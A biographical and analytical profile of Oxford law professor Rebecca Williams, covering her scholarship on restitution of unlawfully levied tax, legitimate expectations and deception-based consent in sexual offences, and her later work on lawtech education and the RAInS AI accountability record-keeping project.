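# Rebecca Williams, Oxford professor of public law and criminal law: her career and work

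## Education, academic posts and the book on unjust enrichment

Rebecca Williams is Professor of Public Law and Criminal Law at the University of Oxford and a fellow of Pembroke College. Her first research dealt with the legal basis on which people can recover money that a public body had no power to take, a question that turned out to involve billions of pounds. Appeal judges in England have cited her on that subject. Her name may also be familiar from debates about algorithmic decision-making (ADM), the use of a computer procedure to make a decision or to inform the official who makes it. In October 2025 she spoke at the launch of the *Cambridge Handbook of Generative AI and the Law*, according to OxTalks, Oxford's listing of talks.

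Much of her work starts from judicial review, in which a court decides whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether it decided well. The court may declare a tax regulation void, but this does not by itself return anybody's money. A taxpayer with no adequate statutory refund scheme has to sue in unjust enrichment, the branch of private law that lets a person recover a benefit that another gained at their expense without legal justification. Lawyers call the repayment restitution.

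Elliott, Häcker and Mitchell, in their *Introduction* to the essay collection *Restitution of Overpaid Tax* (2013), explain that an English court asks whether the defendant was enriched, whether this was at the claimant's expense, and whether the enrichment was unjust, meaning that the facts match or closely resemble a situation in which courts have ordered repayment before. If the answer to all three is yes, the claimant wins unless the defendant has a defence. The reason that makes an enrichment unjust is called an "unjust factor", and the familiar ones are mistake and duress.

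### Career

Williams studied law at Worcester College, Oxford, from 1994 to 1998, taking the BA and then the Bachelor of Civil Law (BCL), a graduate degree. She wrote her PhD at the University of Birmingham while teaching there from 1998 to 2001. Her first full-time post was at Robinson College, Cambridge, where she was a fellow in law until 2005 and, from 2003, also deputy director of the university's Centre for Public Law. In 2005 she returned to Oxford as an associate professor and fellow of Pembroke College, and she has stayed there since. She became a professor in 2017, around the time she began to move into law and computer science.

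The dates come from her college page, *Professor Rebecca Williams*, which also covers her time abroad. She was scholar in residence at Columbia Law School in New York in the autumns of 2008 and 2009 and returned as a visiting professor in autumn 2017. In spring 2014 she was a visiting professor at the University of Technology, Sydney.

She is admissions co-ordinator for the Oxford Faculty of Law, according to its page *Rebecca Williams*, and holds the Blackstone-Heuston fellowship at Pembroke. She teaches criminal law to first-year undergraduates and administrative law, the body of rules that judicial review enforces, to second-years. Her articles also cover both fields, on subjects ranging from broken official promises to consent obtained by deception.

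### The Woolwich case

The Birmingham thesis became a book, *Unjust Enrichment and Public Law* (2010), which compares England, France and the European Union. The section on England begins with a dispute about interest.

The Woolwich Equitable Building Society was a savings and mortgage lender. In 1986 the government made regulations that purported to tax interest and dividends that building societies had paid out before 6 April of that year. The Woolwich thought the regulations invalid even in draft, but it paid £42,426,431 in June 1986, £2,856,820 in September and £11,714,969 the following March, just under £57 million in all. It applied for judicial review the day after the first payment.

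The trial judge, Nolan J, explained why the Woolwich paid a tax it believed to be unlawful, and the report of *Woolwich Equitable Building Society v Inland Revenue Commissioners* (1992) reproduces his explanation. The Woolwich would have been the only building society to refuse, and customers might have concluded that it could not meet its debts. It also feared penalties. If it lost, it would owe interest that it could not deduct from its own tax, and this would be far more than it could earn by investing the money in the meantime. Nolan J accepted that in practice it had little choice.

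He declared the regulations void on 31 July 1987. The Court of Appeal reversed his decision, but the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, restored his order in 1990 on a narrower ground than the Woolwich had wanted. A minister told Parliament, in the Hansard record *Woolwich case*, that the Lords had held by four to one that the government could make regulations covering the transitional period, but unanimously that it could not apply the 1985–86 tax rates to that period.

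By then the Inland Revenue had repaid the £57 million with interest from the date of Nolan J's ruling, but it refused to pay interest for the months before. Under the statute, a court could award that interest only on a debt, counted from the day the right to repayment arose. The Woolwich therefore had to show that the Revenue had owed it the money from the moment of payment, and had not repaid it merely as a favour. The established unjust factors did not support its claim. The Woolwich had made no mistake, since it believed all along that the tax was invalid, and the ordinary prospect of tax enforcement did not amount to duress.

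On 20 July 1992 the House of Lords found for the Woolwich by three votes to two. The dissenters relied on the absence of improper pressure. McKendrick noted in *Restitution of Unlawfully Demanded Tax* that the common law had never before entitled people to recover what a public body had taken from them by an *ultra vires* demand, meaning one beyond its legal powers. The judges left unclear exactly what the right was based on.

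### A public law reason in a private law claim

Lawyers came to call the new ground "the Woolwich unjust factor". Williams thinks they named the rule after its case because they had not worked out what the rule is. She restated her answer in an eight-page article, also called *Unjust Enrichment and Public Law* (2015), in the journal *Judicial Review*.

Judges and scholars had offered four explanations of *Woolwich*: the illegality of the demand, the Revenue's incapacity to make it, the inequality between state and taxpayer, and the absence of any legal basis for the payment. None of them was enough alone. Williams argues that all four describe aspects of the same public law event. A public authority can compel people in ways that a private person cannot, which makes the parties unequal. It can do so only within limits, so a demand outside them is illegal and beyond the authority's capacity.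 An act outside those limits is also void from the start, so the payment never had a legal basis. On her account, restitution is due because the payment or receipt was *ultra vires*.

She calls the resulting claim a hybrid. Private law determines whether the public body was enriched at the claimant's expense, public law provides the reason for repayment, and defences draw on both.

Williams rejects both a wholly public law approach and a wholly private law one. The Supreme Court of Canada took the first in *Kingstreet Investments* (2007), treating repayment solely as a public law remedy. Williams objects that public law alone would not necessarily give the payer a right to the money, and that it has no settled way of separating the defendant's gain from the claimant's loss. A wholly private law approach, in her view, makes private lawyers recreate rules that public law already has. In the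 book she works through eight questions that *Woolwich* left open, including whether the claimant must have protested, what kinds of invalidity count and which bodies the rule covers. Administrative lawyers already have a law of invalidity and a test for what is a public body, so on the hybrid view several of these questions already have answers.

The local authority swaps cases are her best illustration. In an interest rate swap, two parties exchange interest payments on a notional sum, usually a fixed rate against a floating one. Local authorities had made such contracts with banks, but in *Hazell v Hammersmith and Fulham* the House of Lords held that they had no power to do so. Both sides had made payments under the void contracts, so sometimes the bank sued and sometimes the authority did.

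The courts looked for private law reasons to unwind the payments. One judge relied on absence of consideration, meaning that the payer had received nothing legally valid in return. In *Kleinwort Benson v Lincoln* (1998) the House of Lords abolished the rule that nobody could recover money paid under a mistake of law. It then had to decide whether a bank could have been "mistaken" when its understanding of the law had been correct at the time. For Williams these extra reasons are "at best a fifth wheel on the coach". In her view, the transfer was void because the authority lacked the power, and that is reason enough to unwind it whichever side is claiming.

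### Which claim may the taxpayer choose?

The more contentious part of the book concerns claims where mistake and *Woolwich* are both available. This part grew out of *Metallgesellschaft*, a 2001 judgment of the European Court of Justice (ECJ) on advance corporation tax. British companies paid this tax early and set it off against their main tax bill later. A subsidiary with a British parent could elect to skip the early payment, while one with a foreign parent could not. The total bill was the same, but the foreign-owned company lost the use of its money in the meantime. The ECJ held that this breached European law. As Trstenjak (2012) summarises in *Littlewoods Retail Ltd and Others*, an opinion she wrote as an adviser to that court, the taxpayer could therefore claim the interest that accrued between the early payment and the date the tax lawfully fell due.

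English courts then had to find a domestic claim for enforcing that right, and the choice mattered because the possible claims had different time limits. A *Woolwich* claim expires six years after payment. For a mistake claim, the six years run from the day the claimant discovered the mistake or could with reasonable diligence have discovered it. In *Deutsche Morgan Grenfell* (2006), the House of Lords reversed the Court of Appeal, which had confined the taxpayer to a *Woolwich* claim, and let the taxpayer choose between the two.

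Williams argues that the Court of Appeal was right. Where an *ultra vires* event caused the transfer, she would make that event the only permitted reason for restitution, because framing the claim as mistake obscures the public law questions. She also points out that Parliament tried in 2004 and 2007 to cut off the longer time limit for mistaken tax payments without proper transitional arrangements, and that both statutes turned out to breach EU law. The claims in the Franked Investment Income (FII) litigation alone were worth up to about £5 billion.

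The law lords objected on principle. Lord Hope relied on the rule that a claimant with two good claims may pick either. He later said it would be odd if a claimant had to choose the remedy that best suited his opponent. Williams replies that public law already displaces private law in some areas. Since *O'Reilly v Mackman* (1983), people who challenge public decisions have often had to use judicial review, which has much shorter deadlines. Lord Walker feared a clash with the EU principle of equivalence, under which claims based on EU law must be treated no worse than similar domestic ones. Williams answers that the ECJ has accepted different rules for public and private defendants so long as the remedy against each is effective.

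The second reply is more convincing. The first shows that her hierarchy would not be new, but not that it would be fair. A company that paid the tax in 1975 would have lost its *Woolwich* claim in 1981, twenty years before tax lawyers generally learned from *Metallgesellschaft* that the system was open to challenge. But Lord Browne-Wilkinson worried in *Kleinwort Benson* that claimants would try to recover decades of payments. Williams accepts the disadvantage to the claimant as a consequence of suing the state.

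### France and the European Union

In the French chapter, Williams considers whether England could end the argument over what the *Woolwich* factor is by adopting the civil law approach, which some English scholars favoured. Courts in civil law systems tend to ask whether an enrichment had a legal basis, and do not require the claimant to point to a recognised unjust factor. Williams concludes from the French experience that the change would not end the argument, because the problem would still have public and private sides. French courts adjust their ordinary rules on enrichment when one party is a public body. Where a public and a private event both bear on a claim, some courts choose one and some the other. She also finds that accommodating public bodies tends to change the private rules.

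The EU part deals with cases like *Metallgesellschaft*, where the illegality comes from European law and the claim for repayment from national law. EU law requires a member state to refund charges levied in breach of EU rules, but leaves the procedure largely to national courts. Williams examines how far each legal order defines the two elements of her hybrid, the *ultra vires* event and the unjust enrichment.

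### Reviewers, critics and judges

Paul S. Davies reviewed *Unjust Enrichment and Public Law* (2010) in the *Law Quarterly Review* in July 2011 and called its account of English law "comprehensive and well argued". The quotation comes from Hart Publishing's description of the book, and publishers choose favourable passages. The book was runner-up for the Society of Legal Scholars' 2011 prize for outstanding scholarship.

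Other specialists disagreed with it. In a chapter summarised by Elliott and colleagues, Charlie Webb prefers a private law explanation that looks at the payer rather than the state. He argues that the Woolwich meant to benefit the Revenue only if the tax was due, and since it was not, the Woolwich never truly consented to the Revenue's gain. Duncan Sheehan and Nelson Enonchong think that claimants should normally be free to choose between claims, and Sheehan adds that Williams's hierarchy would push claimants into more complex and expensive litigation. The editors left the question of principle open but observed that "the trend of recent cases is against Williams".

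The judges had agreed with her on one narrower point. In the UK Supreme Court's *Test Claimants in the Franked Investment Income Group Litigation* (2012), the taxpayers argued that a *Woolwich* claim requires an official demand for the tax. Lord Walker held that it does not, citing pages 40–41 of her book alongside Charles Mitchell, Andrew Burrows and others. Almost every scholar in the field took that view, so he was not endorsing the hybrid theory by citing her. Lord Sumption denied that tax is recoverable simply because it was not due. In his view, someone who miscalculates their own bill and overpays falls outside *Woolwich*. Williams would let that person recover because the authority has no power to receive the surplus. Webb's reasoning would presumably allow recovery too.

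The Court of Appeal came closer to Williams's view in *Hemming v Westminster City Council* (2013), where sex shop owners reclaimed excessive licence fees. The trial judge had applied the short time limit for judicial review and then extended it. Beatson LJ thought that the limit did not apply. He wrote that the factor that makes the enrichment unjust "is rooted in public law", but that the right to restitution belongs to private law. This remark was not necessary to the decision, but it comes very close to describing Williams's hybrid claim. He cited pages 49–52 of her book, where she asks whether a claimant must bring two separate actions. In her 2015 article, Williams accepts the private law procedure as long as the reason for restitution comes from public law. A footnote in the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Vodafone & others v. OFCOM* (2020) refers to the same paragraph of Beatson LJ's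 judgment.

Her faculty page also claims citations in the ECJ and the High Court of Australia, but does not identify the judgments.

The Supreme Court has since made overpaid tax harder to recover. McMeel, in *Unjust Enrichment in England and Wales*, groups three judgments of 2017 and 2018 with a later FII ruling as narrowing what the state must repay. In these cases the court abandoned its earlier position on compound interest for the use of a taxpayer's money. The law firm HSF Kramer reported in January 2021 that the court had also changed the date from which time runs in claims for mistake of law. Time can now start to run before any court has ruled on the point, once the claimant could reasonably have discovered that it had a worthwhile claim. The court has not adopted Williams's theory, and taxpayers may still choose mistake over *Woolwich*, contrary to her view on hierarchy. But it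 has reduced the main advantage of choosing mistake, which was the longer time limit.

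## Articles on broken official promises and on consent obtained by deception

A public body may promise something and then change its mind, or publish the rules for an application and then apply different ones. English courts handle complaints about this under the doctrine of legitimate expectation, which protects some of the expectations that a public body creates by its promises, practices or policies. The court may order a hearing before the body goes back on its word (procedural protection), make the body keep its word (substantive protection), or only tell the body to decide again and take the expectation into account.

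Williams thinks that the name "legitimate expectation" covers several doctrines. In *The Multiple Doctrines of Legitimate Expectations*, which the *Law Quarterly Review* published in October 2016, she complains that the argument has mostly been about the remedy and too little about the reason for giving one. Judges spoke of "fairness" and "abuse of power", although two appeal judges had already conceded that such phrases do not help decide a particular case. Williams finds three reasons for protecting an expectation. A public body may have gone back on a bargain, mishandled its own policy, or treated like cases differently. What the claimant has to show depends on which of these happened.

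### Promises that resemble contracts

The leading case on bargains is *Coughlan* (1999). Miss Coughlan had severe disabilities after a road accident and needed constant care. Her health authority wanted her to move into Mardon House, a purpose-built home in Exeter, and she moved after the authority promised that it would be her "home for life". The authority later decided to close the building because it cost too much to run, but the Court of Appeal held that breaking the promise would be an abuse of power.

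Critics of *Coughlan* worry that judges were deciding how a health authority should spend its budget. Williams finds the decision less troubling if the case is seen as an exchange, in which the authority used a promise to get Coughlan to do something she did not want to do. She calls such cases "almost-contracts". An authority that does not want to commit itself can make no promise, though it may then fail to get what it wants.

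The claimant in an almost-contract case needs a clear promise and must have been candid with the authority. She must also have given something in return, usually by refraining from doing something. Coughlan, for instance, did not object to the move. Because it is hard to prove why someone did nothing, Williams would reverse the burden of proof. The authority would defeat the claim by proving that the claimant never knew of the promise, or possibly that she would have behaved the same way without it. This is still stricter on claimants than the existing law, under which they can often win without having relied on the promise or even known of it.

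Her other example comes from Hong Kong, where the government had interpreted the right of abode narrowly and very large numbers of people sought judicial review. To limit the number of cases, the government made announcements in the media and sent postcards to people who had already applied. It asked them to take no further action and promised to abide by the result of a test case in the Court of Final Appeal. The court interpreted the right more widely than the government had. The government then asked the Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress for an "interpretation", which in effect contradicted the court's ruling. The applicants sued again, and in *Ng Siu Tung* (2002) the Court of Final Appeal found for those who had received postcards or joined the test cases, but against those who had simply believed the announcements.

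Williams relates this split to *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Co* (1893), where an English court held that a company could make a contractual offer to the whole world, provided the wording was not too vague. The cards contained a clear promise to a limited number of people. But this explanation is incomplete, because someone who heard the announcement and therefore did not sue had given up the same thing as someone with a card, and *Carlill* shows that a promise to the public can bind. Williams does warn courts against rejecting such claims too readily. She points out that after *Ng Siu Tung* the Hong Kong government could probably use postcards again in a similar crisis, but people would have less reason to trust an announcement.

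She makes the same point against the objection that enforcing promises "fetters" an authority (unlawfully binds its discretion in advance). Every contract restricts the parties to some extent. An authority whose promises are worthless may find it harder to govern than one that sometimes has to keep an expensive promise.

Williams says it is not wholly clear why the court in *Coughlan* did not use contract law, since these cases are so close to contract. She thinks that public lawyers are reinventing what private lawyers have already worked out, the reverse of her complaint in the book on unjust enrichment. In contract the usual remedy is damages, with an order to perform the promise secondary, so she suggests that courts consider compensation here too. Private law also distinguishes a bargain from a promise of a gift. When a public body has promised something for nothing, she would require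 it at most to reconsider its decision with the promise in mind.

### Policies, and people caught by a change

More often the authority has published a policy but made no bargain. Williams divides these cases into those where the authority applied a rule other than the published one and those where it replaced one policy with another.

In *Khan* (1984), a man settled in England wanted to adopt his brother's child from Pakistan. The Home Office sent him a letter listing what the Home Secretary would look for: a genuine intention to adopt, the child's welfare, the likelihood that a court would approve the adoption, and an adopter domiciled in the country. It then refused entry because there were no "serious and compelling" reasons to admit the child, a test the letter had not mentioned. The Court of Appeal quashed the refusal.

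The taxpayers in *Gaines-Cooper* (2011) were less successful in relying on a Revenue booklet about when a person counts as having left the United Kingdom. They said they met the booklet's conditions. The Revenue replied that they also had to show a "distinct break" with their former lives, a requirement found in earlier cases, and most of the Supreme Court agreed. Lord Mance dissented because he thought the guidance was meant to spare taxpayers from looking further.

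Williams considers several ways of reconciling the two decisions. The judges may have thought a man adopting a child more deserving than people avoiding tax, though they did not give this as a reason. The only relevant difference she can find is that the booklet carried a "health warning" in its preface, which told readers that the notes were not binding and that their application would depend on the facts. She thinks courts should hesitate before letting such a warning defeat a claim. An authority that prints one is inviting people to telephone and should have staff to answer them.

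To succeed in a case like *Khan*, the claimant needs a reasonably clear published policy or a practice so well established that it amounts to a commitment. The claimant does not have to prove reliance, but the authority can win by proving that the claimant did not know of the policy.

When an authority changes its policy, the people who need protection are those already "in the pipeline". Dr Patel asked the General Medical Council (GMC), which registers doctors in Britain, whether it would recognise an overseas medical qualification, and it replied by email that it would. He enrolled, spent the time and money, and graduated with distinction, but by then the GMC had tightened its rules because of concerns about the quality of overseas degrees. In *Patel* (2013) the Court of Appeal accepted that the GMC could change its policy, but held that it had to make some transitional arrangement for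 him and ordered it to recognise the degree. Williams calls such orders "court-ordered transitional provisions".

Pipeline claimants have to show that the authority could have identified them and that they will leave the pipeline within a reasonable time. Six councils made such a claim in *Luton* (2011), after a new government cancelled a school-building programme on which they had spent heavily. Five had letters approving their outline plans. The sixth, Sandwell, had no such letter for the schools in question, but the government had let it transfer funding from another set of schools that had approval. The judge held that the government should have consulted Sandwell too. Williams infers that it is enough if an authority could have found out who was affected, even if it never did. The councils won only a right to be consulted, and the judge warned them against false hope.

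### Unequal treatment and the case for one doctrine

The last group of claimants may have expected nothing. In *Nadarajah* (2005), a case against the Home Secretary, the claimant argued that the government should have applied a policy to him as it did to others, whether or not he had heard of it. Williams thinks the wrong here is unequal treatment, so it should not matter whether a claimant knew of the policy or relied on it. A claimant needs to compare their case with others. The more people the authority has treated better, the stronger the claim, and the authority's natural defence is that the claimant's case differs from the rest. In *Rashid* (2008) the comparison failed because the court knew almost nothing about the other cases.

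Other scholars have tried to keep the doctrine unified. In a 2012 working paper that Williams cites, Perry and Ahmed proposed a rule-based account to cover promises, practices and policies. Williams objects that any theory wide enough to fit such different cases must be fairly general, and public officials need to know what to do in particular ones. But she asks the same three questions, taken from an earlier judgment, about every category: what the authority has committed itself to, whether it has acted unlawfully in relation to that commitment, and what the court should do. A defender of a single doctrine could build on these questions and on her recurring argument that authorities benefit in the long run from being reliable.

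Williams anticipates the objection that new boundaries will produce new litigation. In *The Multiple Doctrines of Legitimate Expectations* she answers that courts already distinguish bargains from gifts and promises from policies. She adds that the boundaries matter little because in most cases any of the existing remedies remains available. That is less reassuring in a case like *Patel*. The GMC emailed Dr Patel a specific assurance, which looks like a promise, but Williams groups the case with changes of policy because the GMC was not trying to induce him to do anything. Had she treated the email as a promise made for nothing in return, he might have received only a fresh decision, and the GMC could have refused him again. She says her categories are not meant to be rigid, but when a case falls between two of them, the choice of category can decide who wins.

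### Deception and consent to sex

In criminal law, Williams has worked on the question of which deceptions make apparent consent to sex legally ineffective.

Under section 74 of the Sexual Offences Act 2003, a person consents if they agree by choice and have the freedom and capacity to make that choice. Section 76 rules out consent automatically if the defendant intentionally deceived the other person about the nature or purpose of the act, or impersonated someone they knew personally. Courts must apply the general definition in section 74 to every other lie. Before 2003 prosecutors could use a separate offence of procuring sex by false pretences, but Parliament repealed it without a replacement.

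In a 2008 article in the *Law Quarterly Review*, "Deception, Mistake, and Vitiation of the Victim's Consent", Williams suggested that consent should fail in three categories of case, which she called "non est factum" cases, physical difference and legal qualification. *Non est factum*, Latin for "it is not my deed", is a plea in contract law for someone who signed a fundamentally different kind of document from the one they thought they were signing. The closest criminal parallel is *Flattery* (1877), in which a man had sex with a woman under the pretence of treating her. The court upheld his rape conviction because she had consented only to a surgical operation (Murray 2023, *Sexual Offences and Defined Consent*).

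In a chapter for the Criminal Law Reform Now Network's *Reforming the Relationship between Sexual Consent, Deception and Mistake* (2023), Williams again listed all three categories as ones that courts could adopt. The Network brings academics and practising lawyers together to draft law reforms, and the report contains ten rival proposals.

She uses physical difference to challenge the distinction the courts have drawn between *Assange* and *Lawrance*. *Assange* (2011) was an extradition case, so the court was not trying the allegations. It held that if a woman had made clear she would consent only with a condom, a jury could find that she did not consent to sex without one. In *Lawrance* (2020), a man repeatedly and falsely told a woman that he had had a vasectomy, and she made clear that she would agree to unprotected sex only on that basis. A jury convicted him of rape, but the Court of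 Appeal overturned the conviction. It held that a deception must be "closely connected" to the performance of the sexual act. A condom is a physical restriction on the act, whereas the lie about the vasectomy concerned only the risk of pregnancy.

Williams answers that both women had refused the presence of something physical, semen in one case and sperm in the other. She says the same of *R (F)* (2013), where a man broke an agreement to withdraw before ejaculation, and of *B* (2006), where a man had not disclosed that he had HIV. The courts held that consent could fail in *R (F)* but not in *B*. In *McNally* (2013), the complainant believed that the defendant was a boy. The court held that this deception could vitiate consent, although Williams sees no physical difference between the act the complainant agreed to and the act that took place. She suspects that a test as loose as "closely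 connected" lets judges apply their own sense of what matters, which risks discrimination.

Murray and Beattie (2021), in *Conditional consent and sexual offences*, also think *Lawrance* was wrongly decided, but for a different reason. They trace the "closely connected" test to *Monica* (2018), a case about an undercover police officer who had a sexual relationship under a false identity. The events in *Monica* took place in 1997, and the judges assumed for the sake of argument that the 2003 Act did not change the meaning of consent. In *Lawrance* the Court of Appeal treated that assumption as settled. Murray and Beattie also show that the judges in *Assange* set aside the physical difference a condom makes and asked whether the man had broken a condition of the woman's consent. They would let a person make consent conditional on anything, provided the prosecution also proves that the defendant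 had no reasonable belief in consent.

This is a problem for Williams's categories as well as for the Court of Appeal. If section 74 protects choice, it is hard to see why a choice should count only when it concerns something physical. Her categories would be more predictable than the current test, but they too would exclude some lies that were decisive for the person deceived.

### Rape by fraud

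Her proposal for new legislation drops that restriction. Williams starts from the difference between sex and violence. The law on violence aims to minimise it, but sex is normally a good thing, and the law has to separate the acts people choose from those they do not. She compares this with property, which people give away and exchange all the time, and the criminal law intervenes when someone obtains it in the wrong way.

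Property offences differ according to the wrongful method used. Theft can involve stealth, robbery involves force, blackmail involves pressure, and fraud involves deception or the abuse of a position of trust. Williams matches each of these with sexual cases. For example, sex with a sleeping person corresponds to theft by stealth, while *Assange*, *Lawrance* and *McNally* correspond to fraud. She would replace the single offence of rape with "rape by stealth", "rape by force", "rape by fraud" and so on, and divide sexual assault in the same way. Each name would record both the interference with sexual autonomy and the further wrong in the method. She keeps the word "rape" because it will matter to victims and because legislators will not want to look soft on the crime.

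The difficulty is how much "rape by fraud" would cover. Williams acknowledges that the law of fraud covers deception about any subject, as long as the deceiver intends a gain or a loss. In a chapter of the same report, Amit Pundik agrees that it is odd to punish someone who lies for money but not someone who lies for sex, but shows how far this could reach with the example of a person who hides an affair from a partner who would refuse sex if they knew. If every decisive deception counts, that person commits an offence each time the couple have sex, and Pundik cites data suggesting that more than a fifth of spouses are unfaithful. Pundik would not call sex obtained by deception rape at all.

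Williams replies that the law can lead public opinion, as it did on drink-driving and domestic violence. That may be true, but it does not show that the unfaithful partner deserves a conviction for rape.

Rachel Clement Tolley, in another chapter, would also let almost any deception invalidate consent, but with exceptions for people who have strong reasons to lie. Examples include a woman who tells an abusive partner that she has stopped using contraception, and people who conceal their HIV status or that they are transgender. Clement (2018), in the Oxford thesis *Deception, mistake, privacy and consent*, gives the underlying argument that one person's right to sexual integrity has to be balanced against the other's rights, above all privacy. Williams's scheme needs similar exceptions. She worries that the present law discriminates in cases like *McNally*, yet she lists *McNally* among the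 parallels to fraud, and the property-law rules she would borrow contain no exception for such a defendant.

The comparison with property may also have limits. Sullivan and Simester, in *Consent in Modern Criminal Law* (2023), argue that the central concern in sexual cases is justice between the two people, whereas in commerce courts may also consider how a ruling would affect the whole system of trade, and so may accept a very thin kind of consent. If they are right, Williams can still use the structure of the property offences as a model, but the rules will need more adaptation than she expects.

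The Criminal Law Reform Now Network adopted none of the ten proposals in full. It accepted that sex by deception is a distinct wrong and noted that property law draws a similar distinction. But it recommended one new offence, "inducing a person to engage in sexual activity by deception", and would leave the existing definition of consent unchanged. The defendant must, without reasonable excuse, have lied about something he knew to be important to the other person's decision or deliberately withheld such information. Lying about a vasectomy to someone who had made it a condition of sex would seem to qualify. The maximum sentence where the offence involved penetrative sex would be life imprisonment, as for rape.

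Williams had argued against simply adding an offence to the 2003 Act. She reasoned that the act is already a crime if the victim did not consent, and that the Act gives no reason to punish it if the victim did. The Network avoided this difficulty by leaving consent out of the definition, so that the prosecution would have to prove the deception and its effect. A group of academics still wanted a separate offence of "rape by deception" because they feared people would take the new crime less seriously than rape. The Network refused, partly because a defendant might lie to obtain lesser sexual contact that then went further, leaving prosecutors to decide which offence to charge.

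## The move into law and computer science from 2017

In March 2017 Williams and five other academics from Oxford's law faculty and business school proposed a year of workshops on the "Mechanisation of Law". According to Oxford Law Faculty's *Mechanisation of Law* (2017), they wanted to find out how far machines could take over tasks such as interpreting the law and deciding cases, and how this would affect lawyers' jobs and ideas of legal responsibility. Williams was to lead a workshop on data security that July. The proposal appears to be the earliest dated sign of her interest in technology.

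Williams lists a £10,000 grant from Oxford's John Fell Fund for 2017–18, meant to bring together a team that could then apply for a much larger grant. At the workshop on data, computer scientists gave short papers and law lecturers commented on them, according to Oxford Law Faculty's *Mechanisation of Law (John Fell Fund Workshop)*. By 2019 she was working on two projects worth more than £1 million each, the first on keeping records of how people build AI systems and the second on AI in legal practice. She credits the seminars with winning the grant for the second project.

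Williams does not seem to have published a personal account of why she moved into law and computer science. The closest is her comment in the University of Oxford's *Oxford to be key player in new AI accountability project* that "the law can only require what is technically possible", so lawyers should let the technology lead them. This explains why she wanted to work with computer scientists, but not why algorithms first interested her. She also kept working on her older subjects. She published a chapter on deception and sexual consent in 2023 and, with David Freeman Engstrom of Stanford, the handbook chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Law* in February 2026.

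### A course for lawyers and computer scientists

The project on legal practice, "Unlocking the Potential of Artificial Intelligence for English Law", received £1.2 million in public research funding and began in 2019. John Armour, an Oxford law professor, led it, and Williams ran the part on education. Her team interviewed legal organisations about what lawyers would need to learn. In *LawTech Education* (2021), Williams and Janeček report five gaps in lawyers' skills and knowledge. Lawyers needed to understand how computer scientists think, to notice when they held useful data, and to look at a client's problem as a designer would. They also needed more commercial awareness and more knowledge of the law and ethics of digital technology.

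In October 2019, Oxford began offering a course called Law and Computer Science. Williams runs it with Tom Melham, a professor of computer science. Václav Janeček, a researcher in law and technology, helped to design it. *Education at the Interface*, from Oxford's Department of Computer Science, lists the course as an option for master's students in either subject and for fourth-year computer science undergraduates. The conveners admit equal numbers of law and computer science students, and staff from both departments teach in every session.

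The course has sixteen sessions. The first three compare how the two professions think, and the next four cover the automation of legal work. Eight more each cover one area of law, including property law and cryptocurrencies, competition law and colluding algorithms, and criminal liability and digital evidence. The last session draws the themes together. Meanwhile, mixed groups build a legal product using language-processing software or a blockchain (a shared digital ledger) and pitch it to outside experts as if seeking investment. One group designed an email plug-in that spots requests to erase personal data. Another project looked for contradictions in contracts.

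In the Oxford Law Faculty's *Creating ‘bilingual’ thinkers*, Williams says she wants lawyers to be able to have productive conversations with computer scientists. She does not intend to teach them to code. Williams and Janeček think the course has filled the gaps that the interviews found, but their evidence is a survey of its first students, and they quote comments from it without giving figures. One law student complained that differences in method and language made it hard for a group to agree, but then decided that this was part of the training.

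Oxford now plans a full degree, an MSc in Law, Governance and AI, for entry in 2027/28. The law faculty is developing it with the politics department, although the course's organisers had earlier been gathering evidence for an MSc in Law and Computer Science.

Williams, Melham and Janeček set up the Oxford LawTech Education Programme (OLTEP) for practising lawyers in 2020. They planned the pilot with the Government Legal Department, whose lawyers advise ministries, and the law firm Slaughter and May. One module covered algorithms in the public sector, and the other covered digital literacy and misunderstandings between lawyers and IT specialists. They taught it all online because of the pandemic.

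Almost 700 people took part in the pilot phase. By September 2026 the total had passed 1,300, according to Oxford University Innovation's *Preparing lawyers for a tech-enhanced future* (2026), so the pilot may account for about half of everyone OLTEP has taught. The programme's main modules now last ten weeks, which probably limits the numbers. In the University of Oxford's *Training lawyers for a digital world*, Janeček says the aim is to train at least a fifth of practising lawyers, and the programme is a long way from that. A newer module covers generative AI in law firms, especially the risks of using client data with such tools. The three directors have also recently published on client data.

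### A flight recorder for AI

The other project arose from the worry that after an accident involving an AI system, nobody would be able to tell what had gone wrong or who was responsible. In May 2018 Oxford announced a £1.1 million grant from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public funder, for Realising Accountable Intelligent Systems (RAInS). Oxford Law Faculty's *A project co-led by Professor Rebecca Williams is awarded a grant* compares the intended result to an aircraft's flight recorder. Developers would keep a tamper-proof record of a system and could share it with the authorities after an incident or complaint. Peter Edwards, a computer scientist at Aberdeen, led the project, which also involved Cambridge and Heriot-Watt and ran from January 2019 to June 2022. Williams worked on the problems such systems create for existing law.

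The computer scientists built a prototype called the Accountability Fabric, which consists of three tools. *The Accountability Fabric* (Markovic, Naja and colleagues, 2021) explains how they fit together. A project manager or regulator first uses the Plan Designer to set out the steps of the work and the information that people must record at each one. For a machine learning system, which is software that builds a statistical model from data, the steps might be to split the data in two, train the model on one part and test it on the other. The plan can also require the developers to list the model's limitations.

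As the work goes on, developers enter this information into the Provenance Collector, either through a web form that the software generates from the plan or by importing data from a documentation tool they already use. Each entry links an activity to its result and to a named person. It might show that Alice trained the model, when she started and finished, and that the model has a gender bias. The software can warn developers when something is missing and detect impossible claims, such as an evaluation dated before the model existed. After a failure, a lawyer or investigator searches the records with the Audit Manager.

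The names let an investigator distinguish between people involved in the same fault. *Using Knowledge Graphs to Unlock Practical Collection, Integration, and Audit of AI* (Naja, Markovic and colleagues, 2022), which Williams co-authored, gives an example. If Alice produced a faulty design and Bob followed it, Alice is accountable, and possibly Bob is too, but only Bob is accountable if he departed from a sound design. Bob is therefore expected to log any departure in the system and justify it.

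The team drew up 127 questions that readers of the records should be able to answer. Many came from official guidelines and earlier research. Those the team added were mostly about people, such as who approved a component and who checked that it complied with the law.

Naja and colleagues used 96 of the questions to compare their format with Datasheets, Model Cards and FactSheets, three popular templates for documenting AI. Their format covered what the templates covered and more. However, two of the paper's authors made the comparison, and they checked only whether each format had a place to record the answers. The team also demonstrated the prototype to five legal experts and ten computing experts. Both groups liked having a common structure but agreed that the record-keeping could become a burden. These tests do not show whether developers with a deadline would fill in the records honestly,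 or whether an investigator could use them to find the cause of a real failure. The team left user trials to later work.

The flight recorder comparison also overstates what the prototype did. A flight recorder records an aircraft in use, but by 2022 the prototype covered the design and building of a system and not its installation or use.

### Transparency and answerability

Williams also led a 2022 paper in *Data & Policy* on the purpose of such records, *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*. In it, she, Cloete and their colleagues complain that official AI principles call for "transparency" and "accountability" without defining them closely or providing a way to enforce them.

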